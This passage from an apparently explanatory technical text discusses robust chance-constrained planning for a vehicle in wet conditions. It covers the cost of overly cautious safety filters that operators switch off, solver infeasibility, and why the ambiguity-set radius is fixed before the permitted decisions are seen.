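An overcautious system gives no protection when its users disable it. The vehicle collides on about 0.012% of wet passes at the KL clearance and on 3.7% under the ordinary constraint. If impatient operators return to the ordinary constraint on more than 27% of passes, the overall collision rate exceeds 1%, and a system with a clearance of 3.02 that operators always leave on would be safer. The same calculation applies if customers buy a faster vehicle from a less careful competitor.

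This is a serious objection to very wide sets. In Seo and Bajcsy's tests, doubling the radius made the safety filter reject 73% of the safe states, and few operators would tolerate that for long. But the objection depends on what people do when a system refuses to act. If they stop the vehicle or take the dry road, the caution works as intended. A company that wants a smaller radius should have evidence about what people would likely do instead. Without that evidence, it could use the same argument against any safety measure.

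The downside of this protection is harder to judge when no decision satisfies the constraint. That infeasibility is often useful information about the model, but engineers have to find out what caused it.

With the general mixed-integer program, the solver found no permitted plan within an hour for 8 of Xie's 20 yes-or-no packing problems with a 10% risk level. It found the best plan for each of those eight in at most 31 minutes when it used a version designed for yes-or-no decisions.

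If there really is no permitted decision, the engineers can examine the worst distribution in the set. For the type-1 ball at the lower cap, that distribution includes an error that puts the vehicle about 2,400 standard deviations off its line. If that is physically impossible, the set is too wide, and the engineers should add a limit on the error. In the rain example, the worst case was a steering failure, so the next test would be a few dozen wet runs on a closed track to see whether it happens.

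If engineers shrink the radius of the ambiguity set until some decision satisfies the chance constraint, they are fitting the radius to the planner's options, and the guarantee covers only model errors small enough to permit that decision. To prevent this, they can set the radius before they see which decisions it permits, and record a reason for every later change. They also need a default action, such as stopping, whose safety they have established separately, because the vehicle has to do something while they investigate why no decision satisfies the constraint.
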